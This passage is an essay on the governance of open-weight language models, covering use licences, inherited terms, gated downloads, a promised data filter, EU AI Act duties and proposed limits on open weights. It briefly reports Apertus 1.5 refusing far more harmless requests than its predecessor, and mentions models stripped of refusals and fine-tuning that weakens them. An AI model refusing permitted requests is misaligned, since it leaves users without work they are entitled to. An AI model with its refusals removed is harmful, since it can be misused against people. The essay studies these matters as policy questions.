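The general version of the licence relies on distributors for this. Anyone who passes the model on must include the restrictions as an "enforceable provision" in their own agreement with the next user. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL M Unclear*, wonders how far the drafters wanted to pursue unethical uses, as opposed to expressing concern about them, and thinks the terms could have done more. (This Mitchell did not write the model card paper.)

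A licence like this can still influence careful companies. SK Telecom's *BigScience RAIL Guide* states that a custom model fine-tuned from BLOOM must keep the same restrictions. It also discusses a hiring tool that recommends candidates but leaves the final decision to a person, and refers that case to the company's open-source office for review instead of approving it outright. Without the licence, that review might not happen. But companies with an office for checking licences are among the users least likely to run a scam.

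At least one such licence was written specifically for small languages. The RAIL Initiative lists a version by SIL International, an organisation that works on minority languages. SIL wanted to release models of indigenous languages while guarding against uses that might harm the communities that speak them. The licence goes some way towards protecting a community after its language is in a public model, although SIL, rather than the community, governs the licence.

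Responsible-use licences remain a minority. McDuff and colleagues found that, of the roughly 650,000 models on Hugging Face that had a licence in 2025, 12.1% had one with restrictions on behaviour and 61.5% had an ordinary open-source licence.

### How terms follow the base model

A developer that adapts another company's model can't freely choose the licence for the result. The Swallow team built Llama 3.1 Swallow from Meta's Llama 3.1, so the model's users have to comply with Meta's licence, including its list of forbidden uses.

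Training data can bring in a third company's terms. For the instruction-tuned versions, the Swallow team used Google's Gemma 2 to translate one set of prompts and responses into Japanese and write another from scratch. Google's terms and use policy for Gemma may also cover a model trained on Gemma's responses. Chae and colleagues point out that what counts as a derivative work is much less clear for models than for software, because the term might extend to a model's outputs and to other models trained on them.

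For Qwen3 Swallow, released in February 2026, the Swallow team "carefully curated and rebuilt the training data" so that it could release the model under the Apache 2.0 license. It also checked the licensing of the mathematics problems used in reinforcement learning. The team had also switched the base model from Meta's Llama to Alibaba's Qwen3.

For a Japanese company, the new terms are simpler and safer, since it no longer has to work out what Meta and Google allow. But the change removed Meta's ban on harmful uses, and the Swallow team didn't replace it with one of its own. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but according to Chae and colleagues, neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. It's therefore doubtful that the policy binds anyone who downloads Qwen3, let alone anyone who downloads a Japanese model made from it.

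In principle, inherited restrictions should survive every later adaptation. In practice, people often drop them:

- Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced 1.6 million models into 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, the application's developers removed restrictive clauses by choosing a permissive licence.
- *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found that licences tend to become more permissive as people adapt models. The licences that people most often moved away from were mainly those of Llama and Gemma, although Gemma's terms require anyone who shares an adapted version to include a copy of the agreement.

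Many of these people probably didn't read the original terms. Whatever the reason, a deployer who finds a Llama-based model labelled "Apache 2.0" may be subject to restrictions that aren't on the label.

Restrictive terms can also hinder repairs. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes text-to-speech models for Central Kurdish built from weights restricted to non-commercial use. A Kurdish developer can use the models for research, but it's legally uncertain whether they may publish a fix for a known fault in how the models handle numbers, or adapt a voice to another variety of Kurdish. A developer who wanted to publish an update that improves a language model's refusals could face the same problem. For a language with few developers, this uncertainty could leave a fault unfixed for years.

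### The redistribution problem

Apertus combines the Apache 2.0 licence with an acceptable use policy and a gated download. To download version 1.5 from Swiss AI, a user must log in to Hugging Face, agree to the licence and the policy, and share an email address and username.

Requiring users to click to accept its policy gives Swiss AI a stronger legal position than linking to the policy would. US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, as in a 2014 case against the bookseller Barnes & Noble that Chae and colleagues cite.

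But the click binds only the person who makes it. In *Apertus*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum about the first release, a participant described how the policy can get lost:

1. Anna accepts the policy and downloads Apertus.
2. She puts an unmodified copy on another page under Apache 2.0, which allows her to share it.
3. Ben downloads her copy. He has to comply with Apache 2.0, but he has never agreed to the use policy.

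According to a forum participant, Anna may still have obligations under the policy, but Ben has none. This reading doesn't have the authority of a court ruling, but it fits the argument by Chae and colleagues that Apache 2.0 leaves no room for added limits.

Someone has already done roughly what Anna does. *Apertus 8B 2509 ungated* offers the first 8-billion-parameter base model "without privacy-violating gating mechanism". The uploader copied the policy into the model card, so downloaders can read it but don't have to accept it.

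Some people who republish a model's weights choose to keep the developer's access conditions. andreasmartin published *apertus v1.5 8b text*, a smaller, text-only version of Apertus 1.5, and asks users to accept the same licence and policy before downloading it. Apache 2.0 doesn't require this, so Swiss AI was relying on a volunteer's goodwill.

When a copy of the first release circulates without its policy, the loss probably doesn't matter much, because the policy didn't forbid any uses. The September 2025 text, reproduced in the card *Apertus*, mainly requires users to protect ETH Zurich and EPFL against legal claims arising from their use of the model and to take responsibility for any personal data they process. Without the policy, the universities lose some legal protection.

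The loss would be greater for a policy with real prohibitions. A developer could prevent it by requiring everyone who shares the model to pass the restrictions on, as BLOOM did. But the model would then no longer be open source in the usual sense, which might put off some of the companies and public bodies that a national project wants to attract.

### Could a developer enforce a use policy?

Suppose a gang uses an open-weight model to write messages that appear to come from a Swiss bank, and the developer's policy forbids fraud. To enforce the policy, the developer would have to:

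- find out that the messages came from its model
- identify the people who sent them
- show that they had accepted the policy, or that it bound them in some other way
- bring a case in a country where a judgment would have some effect

Developers may be unable to detect violations of these licences, which is the first step in enforcing them. McDuff and colleagues describe the tools for tracking whether people follow the licences as "severely lacking". Software companies can scan published code to see whether someone has used their work, but a scan can't show what that person is using it for. Fingerprints that identify a model, or watermarks in its text, might eventually help. For now, McDuff and colleagues suggest better ways for the public to report violations.

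A gated download wouldn't help much with the second step. In 2025, the Apertus download form asked for a name, country and affiliation and recorded a location based on the user's IP address. The notice for version 1.5 mentions only an email address and username. Collecting less is better for users' privacy and removes one reason for people to make ungated copies, but a criminal can easily open a new email account.

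Even if the developer identified the gang, the police could already charge it with fraud, which carries heavier penalties than breaking a licence. A use policy therefore adds very little protection against criminals.

A use policy is more useful against businesses that can be identified, such as a company that sells an automated hiring tool in breach of the terms. The company has a reputation and assets to lose, and might change its product after a letter from the developer's lawyers. The policy can also cover conduct that is harmful but legal, which the police can't deal with.

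Inherited terms may also go unenforced. Meta wrote the restrictions that apply to Llama 3.1 Swallow, but the people most likely to notice a harmful Japanese chatbot are in Japan. The Swallow team could alert Meta, but Meta might not think one small Japanese company is worth suing.

Some public bodies still value these restrictions. McDuff and colleagues quote PEReN, a French government centre for digital regulation, as preferring very open models whose licence "does not allow unethical usage". Such a licence makes the developer's expectations clear and gives a cautious company a reason to turn down a dubious project, but a developer shouldn't present the licence as a safeguard against people who intend to do harm.

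### The filter that Apertus promised

In its September 2025 policy, Swiss AI made an unusual promise to "regularly provide" a file after release for filtering personal data out of the model's answers. The file would reflect deletion requests from people whose data might appear in the answers, and users were to download and apply it every six months.

The card released with that policy added that no filter was available yet and that users should check back. In July 2026, swiss-ai's *Apertus 70B 2509*, the card for the larger model of the first release, still had this message.

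By then, Swiss AI had changed its approach for version 1.5. In the new card, it again states that there is no output filter, but it no longer tells users to wait for one. Instead, it "endeavours" to handle deletion requests by updating its training-data filters and releasing new weights at least twice a year, and it strongly advises users to download them every six months.

Swiss AI may have had a good reason for not providing the file, such as having received no deletion requests. But neither card gives the number of requests or explains the change, so users can't tell whether Swiss AI broke its promise or had nothing to put in the file.

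The promised file would have contained hashes, which are short codes calculated from a piece of text. Suppose Maria Keller asks Swiss AI to remove her phone number. Swiss AI calculates the number's hash and adds it to the file, which doesn't contain the number in readable form. A deployer's software then calculates the hash of each phone number in an answer and deletes any number whose hash is in the file.

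A filter like this could miss the number if the model wrote it with different spacing, and it would not recognise a description that identified Maria without using a listed detail. Hashes of phone numbers are also fairly easy to reverse, because a computer can hash every possible number and look for matches. Without extra protection, the file could reveal the details that people had asked to have removed.

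Even new weights may retain Maria's number. Swiss AI made Apertus 1.5 by continuing to train version 1.0, so removing the number from the new training data doesn't remove what the old weights had already learned. Further training may weaken that memory, but nobody can assume it's gone.

Training from scratch on filtered data would be much more reliable, but also much more expensive. Xu and colleagues estimate that the original pretraining of Apertus used about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, while the continued pretraining for version 1.5 used about 1.1. A public project is unlikely to repeat the original pretraining every six months. There may also be little personal information to remove, because the team took precautions with it when training the model.

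| Copy already downloaded | With an output filter | With new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Its owner does nothing | No change | No change |
| Its owner follows the advice | Listed details disappear from answers but may remain in the weights | The new copy replaces the old one, but may keep some of what version 1.0 learned |
| Its owner has fine-tuned it | The filter works without retraining | The owner has to repeat the fine-tuning and testing |
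| Its owner wants the personal data | The owner can turn the filter off | The owner can keep the old copy |

Swiss AI could offer both a filter and new weights. The filter would give someone like Maria some protection within days, at least where deployers installed it, while she waited for the new weights. For now, Swiss AI has only promised new weights, which are due by late January 2027 if it keeps to a six-month schedule. The previous gap, between versions 1.0 and 1.5, was more than ten months.

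### What still works after release

Modified open-weight models that no longer refuse harmful requests already circulate. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that people can misuse released models at scale. They rely on the safety training in the weights, the use policy, a channel for data-protection requests and outside testing before release. Only the policy and the request channel operate after release, and both depend on users' cooperation.

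A developer has better tools for helping honest users. The simplest is to release a new version, though some deployers have good reasons not to install it immediately. A hospital that has spent months testing one version can't safely replace it overnight. An update can also make a service worse. Apertus 1.5, for example, refuses far more harmless requests than its predecessor. Developers could make the decision to update easier by separating urgent safety fixes from general improvements, as software companies often do.

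Other organisations that run the model as a service can help spread updates. CSCS (2026), the Swiss supercomputing centre, announced such a service for Apertus 1.5, open to the Swiss academic community. If the centre installs a corrected version, its users get it without doing anything. A developer that keeps in touch with a few large hosts can therefore reach many people who never downloaded the weights.

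A contact list from a gated download lets a developer warn people directly about a serious fault. According to Xu and colleagues, this is one purpose of the Apertus gate. The list misses anyone who got the model from a copy. People who accept the policy on andreasmartin's page probably don't appear on Swiss AI's list either, because that page belongs to a different account. Many people on the list will have tried the model once and deleted it. But an email to several thousand people, including most of the serious deployers, is still much better than a notice on a web page that few of them will visit again.

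A developer can withdraw a faulty version to stop new downloads from its own page, as the Swallow team did within three days for its compressed models. It can also ask Hugging Face or another site to remove someone else's copy, though its grounds for asking depend on the licence. If someone shares a BLOOM derivative without the required restrictions, BigScience can point to a breach of the licence. Swiss AI can't make a similar argument against an ungated copy of Apertus, because Apache 2.0 allows people to share it, so it would have to rely on the site's own rules, such as those on illegal content. Even if the site removes a copy, that only makes the copy harder to find.

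Reports from users can improve the next version, so it is unfortunate that half of the eight model cards compared earlier list no contact for sending them. After the first Apertus release, users mostly complained that the model's answers broke down in long conversations, particularly when they switched languages. The team's benchmarks had not measured this. Xu and colleagues report that the team then added an automated check for it. An English-speaking tester might never have found this fault, which people who switch between German and French during a conversation would notice quickly.

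Reports are even more useful before release, when a developer can still fix a fault for everyone. A month before Apertus 1.5 came out, about 50 engineers and experts from 15 organisations tried the weights. One of these organisations, OnPrem.ai, found that the larger model sometimes called an outside tool for information and then made up the tool's reply. OnPrem.ai traced the fault to a settings file, which the Apertus team corrected before the public could download the model.

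## What does the law require these developers to disclose?

The European Union's AI Act requires misuse testing only for the most powerful models. Makers of smaller open models must mainly disclose what they trained on, and can comply without mentioning the remaining risks. Swiss AI chose to let outside organisations try the Apertus 1.5 weights before release.

The act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. The rules apply to the "provider", meaning whoever develops the model and places it on the EU market under their own name. Offering a model for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market, even if the developer is based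 elsewhere. A company in Bengaluru that trains a model from scratch can therefore become a provider if people in Berlin can download it.

### What open-source developers don't have to do

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
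| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, secure the weights | No | No | Yes |

The documentation in the second row matters most to deployers. It must cover the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses and how to integrate it, and is meant to help companies understand the model's limitations. A good model card does much the same. Developers don't have to provide this documentation if their model qualifies as open source, so a model card that says nothing about safety doesn't necessarily violate the act.

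The European Commission justifies the exemption partly on the ground that open models are already transparent, but their openness makes the architecture much easier to see than the risks. A hospital can't tell from the weights how often a model refuses harmful requests in Tamil. It has to test the model, which the developer could have done once for everyone.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must use a licence that lets anyone access, use, change and share the model. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, also requires the developer to publish the weights and information about the architecture. A licence that bans commercial use, like Cohere's, would probably not qualify. BLOOM's list of forbidden uses might disqualify it too, in which case forbidding harmful uses would add to a developer's paperwork.

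Gated downloads could also put the exemption at risk. According to the trade news site PPC Land, the Commission's guidelines treat collecting personal data in return for access as a way of making money from the model, unless the data is strictly for security and brings no commercial gain. Swiss AI collects contact details through the Apertus 1.5 gate partly to warn users about serious faults. That sounds like a security purpose, and a public project has little to gain commercially from them. But if the Commission disagreed, Swiss AI would lose the exemption and need a representative in the EU, since Switzerland isn't a member. Its training summary doesn't name one.

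### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and order a provider to reduce risks. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. The office now expects providers to have checked whether the rules apply to them and prepared their documents. It has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other people's models, so a deployer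 who can't find an open model's training summary can report that it is missing.

Providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so developers who adapt it can't yet insist on a summary of its training content.

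### What changed in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the act in July 2026. It left the main duties for general-purpose models unchanged, and the law firm Steptoe confirms that it neither suspended nor deferred them. But several other changes affect people who publish or use open weights.

The rules for high-risk systems, such as those that assess whether people are eligible for public benefits, now start on 2 December 2027. For AI built into certain regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028. As amended, Article 25 requires the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model to agree in writing on what information and technical help the maker needs. Suppliers of open-source components other than general-purpose models are exempt.

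Article 25 could become the strongest disclosure duty for open-weight developers. If a company uses Apertus to build a tool for sorting benefit claims, then as Article 25 is worded, Swiss AI would have to agree with that company on the information the company needs, and either side could be fined for failing to do so. It isn't clear how this would work when the developer has never heard of the company. Developers could perhaps prepare a standard agreement with a full set of test results and offer it to anyone who asks.

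Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video have to mark the output as AI-generated. Those with systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A company that turns open weights into a chatbot is normally the chatbot's provider, so it has to mark the output.

Since 2 December, nobody may market an AI system intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. Lawmakers list refusal training as one possible safeguard. They want any correction required after release to take account of how the developer distributed the system, including as open source.

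The ban covers only material that people could produce "without requiring significant technical modification". A developer is probably not responsible if users must retrain the model to produce the material, but would be if a simple jailbreak were enough. Most of the models discussed here generate only text, so the ban will rarely affect them. The ban still shows that the EU can require safeguards in open releases of any size when it considers a harm serious enough.

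### How much training is 10^25 operations?

The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. A standard rule of thumb gives a rough estimate:

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. According to Swiss AI, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 has learned from 17 trillion tokens, including those from version 1.0:

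$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (17 \times 10^{12}) \approx 7.1 \times 10^{24}$$

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 70 billion | 17 trillion | 7.1 × 10^24 | 71% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 8 billion | 19 trillion | 9.1 × 10^23 | 9% |
| Sarvam-105B | 105 billion | 12 trillion | At most 7.6 × 10^24 | At most 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | About 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7% |
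| Sherkala's added training | 8 billion | 45.3 billion | 2.2 × 10^21 | 0.02% |

All of these estimates are below the threshold. They leave out instruction tuning and safety training, which normally take far less computing than pretraining. The figure for Sarvam-105B assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token. If it uses only some of them, the true figure is lower.

Apertus could cross the threshold without becoming a frontier model, because the computation used for each update counts toward the total. Version 1.5 added 2 trillion tokens to the larger model. Four more updates of that size would bring it to 25 trillion tokens and about 1.05 × 10^25 operations. At the promised pace of two releases a year, that would take around two years.

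Swiss AI would then have to notify the Commission within two weeks. It could argue that Apertus doesn't match the most advanced models, and by then it should win that argument easily. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technology makes that necessary. It can also designate a smaller model whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced ones, but this is unlikely for a model that serves mainly one language.

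The threshold of 10^25 operations is a reasonable way to identify models that might help someone build a weapon. It is less suitable for identifying models that might help with fraud, because a small Romansh or Kazakh model could make local scams easier to write and still be far below it.

### When does an adapted model count as a new one?

Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Sherkala and Llama 3.1 8B have nearly the same number of parameters, so it is enough to compare the tokens:

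$$\frac{45.3 \times 10^{9}}{15 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.003 = 0.3\%$$

Koto and colleagues would have had to train on about 5 trillion tokens, 110 times as many as they used, to reach the one-third threshold. Almost no one who adapts a model for a single language will come close. Even the 4 trillion tokens that Swiss AI added to the smaller Apertus model were only 27% of the original 15 trillion, so another organisation doing the same work would not have become a provider.

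Developers of an adapted model like Sherkala-Chat generally don't have to publish a training summary or a copyright policy under these rules. A developer that does pass the one-third threshold has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

The Commission wants to protect small developers. A spokesperson told The Stack that many European businesses adapt existing models, and that those making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened". A small university group could hardly document Llama's original training data even if required to, because Meta has not disclosed it in full.

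But computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification affects safety. Hawkins and colleagues found that fine-tuning on just 1,000 harmless examples can seriously weaken a model's refusals. A separate duty to repeat a basic safety test after fine-tuning and publish the result would be more useful than lowering the one-third threshold, and it would cost a small team far less than full documentation.

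The one-third rule could still change, because the guidelines are not legally binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the act. For now, the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### The training summary for Apertus 1.5

The Commission provides a template for the public summary of training content. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), last updated on 17 July 2026, is a completed example. It is eight pages long and covers both sizes of Apertus 1.5.

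The summary lists more than a dozen large datasets of text, images and speech, with a licence for each. The text comes mainly from web pages in over 1,000 languages, with extra legal, medical and scientific material. The data ends on 28 April 2026. The institute did not buy licences from rights holders, obtain private datasets or train on users' conversations.

It also adds details about the copyright precautions described earlier:

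- The institute removed copies of opted-out websites going back to 2013.
- It excluded datasets whose licences ban commercial use or require people to share adapted versions on the same terms.
- During training, it left out roughly every fiftieth token as a prediction target. The model never learns to predict those tokens, which makes it hard for it to repeat a passage of more than about 50 tokens word for word.

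This is enough detail for an outsider to find possible gaps. For version 1.5, the institute reused its January 2025 list of websites that had opted out. If a Romansh newspaper first blocked AI crawlers in March 2025, older copies of its articles may still be in the data. The summary also lists one speech dataset as partly under a "share-alike" licence, a type the institute says it excludes. The institute may have used only the other part, as it did with two other datasets, but it doesn't say so here.

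The institute ticked "yes" for using web crawlers and for training on AI-generated data, but appears to give no details of either. The AI-generated data may be the most interesting part for a language-specific model, because it can bring in another model's habits and values.

The summary also contains little about safety. The institute describes how it filtered toxic documents out of the training text, but the template doesn't cover refusals, jailbreaks or languages in which the model is weaker. In July 2026, a European deployer could look up which medical images Apertus was trained on, but not how often jailbreaks worked.

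### Who signed the code of practice?

Providers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for models with systemic risk.

Of the developers discussed here, Aleph Alpha, Cohere and Mistral were on the Commission's list of signatories to the code in August 2025. Meta refused to sign, and Alibaba was not on the list. Many adapted models, including Sherkala and Qwen3 Swallow, are therefore built on models whose developers had not signed it.

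The Swiss institute answers "no" when asked whether it has signed the EU's code. But in the same form it refers readers to "our Code of Practice", a document it published with the first Apertus release. A deployer could easily take this to mean that the project had signed the EU's code. A sentence explaining the difference would prevent the confusion.

Signing the codes brings fairly modest legal benefits. In the July amendment, the European Union notes that the codes have "limited legal effect" and don't create a presumption that signatories comply. Signatories got some leniency in the first year, when the AI Office treated incomplete compliance as good faith. Providers that haven't signed are expected to report how they intend to comply by other means. For a small open model, that mostly means explaining its copyright policy and training summary, so whether to sign matters much less than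 it does for a frontier company.

### South Korea, Japan and India

None of these three countries has an equivalent of the EU's public training summary for open models.

| Country | Main rules | Binding on a developer that only publishes weights? |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Safety duties only for very large models; labelling duties mainly for services |
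| Japan | AI Promotion Act of 2025 and government guidelines | General duty to cooperate, with no penalties |
| India | AI governance guidelines of November 2025 | No; other laws still apply |

**South Korea** has the strictest law of the three. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users that they are using it and label its output. The law also requires developers to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, but only if training the model took at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

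Even a large Korean model is unlikely to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 has 750 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. By the same rule of thumb, LG would have had to train it on about 450 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, more than 25 times as many as Apertus 1.5 70B was trained on. LG still published two safety scores for the model, which these safety duties probably didn't require.

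**Japan** relies mainly on cooperation. The government can investigate problems and advise companies, but the act sets no fines. LLM-jp asks its users to follow the government's December 2025 guideline, but its licence doesn't require them to.

**India** has chosen to apply its existing laws, such as those on data protection and online content, instead of passing a general AI law. The multilingual testing that Sarvam AI and BharatGen promised in New Delhi is also voluntary.

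Governments pay for many of these models, which gives them another way to influence the developers. Funding agreements may well contain safety conditions, but there is little sign of them in what developers publish. Sarvam-105B and Qwen3 Swallow both had public support, for example, but neither Sarvam AI's model card nor the Swallow team's project page has a section on safety.

A funding condition would be simpler than a new law. A ministry could withhold the last payment until the developer published safety results in the local language, an over-refusal rate and a contact for reporting faults. This would cost little compared with training the model, and the public would see what it had paid for. The condition wouldn't apply to privately funded developers, but many of the best-known national models depend on public money or public computers.

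### Should governments restrict open weights?

Disclosure doesn't prevent misuse, so some people want governments to ban developers from releasing the weights of dangerous models. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, November 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty.

The case for a ban is that nobody can recall released weights or stop users from removing the refusals. If a future model could give a novice real help with a biological weapon, a warning on its model card would be useless, and the government would have to act before the release. A ban would also have to cover most of the countries that produce strong models, since people can download weights from anywhere.

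A ban would be hardest on countries that adapt foreign models. Existing Kazakh and Japanese models built on Llama and Qwen would keep working, but their developers would have no new base to build on, and the models would fall further behind each year. The Swallow team has already switched from an American base to a Chinese one, and could switch again if only one of those countries closed its models. If both did, the team would have to find a base in Europe or elsewhere, or train its own.

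Many of them would be unable to train a model from scratch. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 330 times as many tokens as Koto and colleagues added for Kazakh. Matching that for a new model of the same size would take roughly 330 times the computing, and there isn't nearly enough Kazakh text. Large countries such as India could probably manage with public support. Speakers of small languages would be more likely to use a foreign company's service, with no control over where their data goes or what the model refuses.

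Developers that already train from scratch would also lose out, because many of them, including the Apertus team, use other developers' open models to judge answers or generate training examples. They could pay for a closed service instead, but its terms might not allow them to train another model on the output.

A limit based on capability would do much less damage than a general ban. For example, if governments restricted only open models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 would remain available. By the rule of thumb, training the 70-billion version took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Most of the adapted models discussed here start from base models no larger than that.

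Computing power is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and better training methods will make smaller models more capable. Tests of dangerous abilities, like those in G42's framework, would be a better basis for restrictions, with computing power used only to decide which models to test. This approach would not affect most language-specific models. It also would not prevent local scams, which require only a small, legal model.
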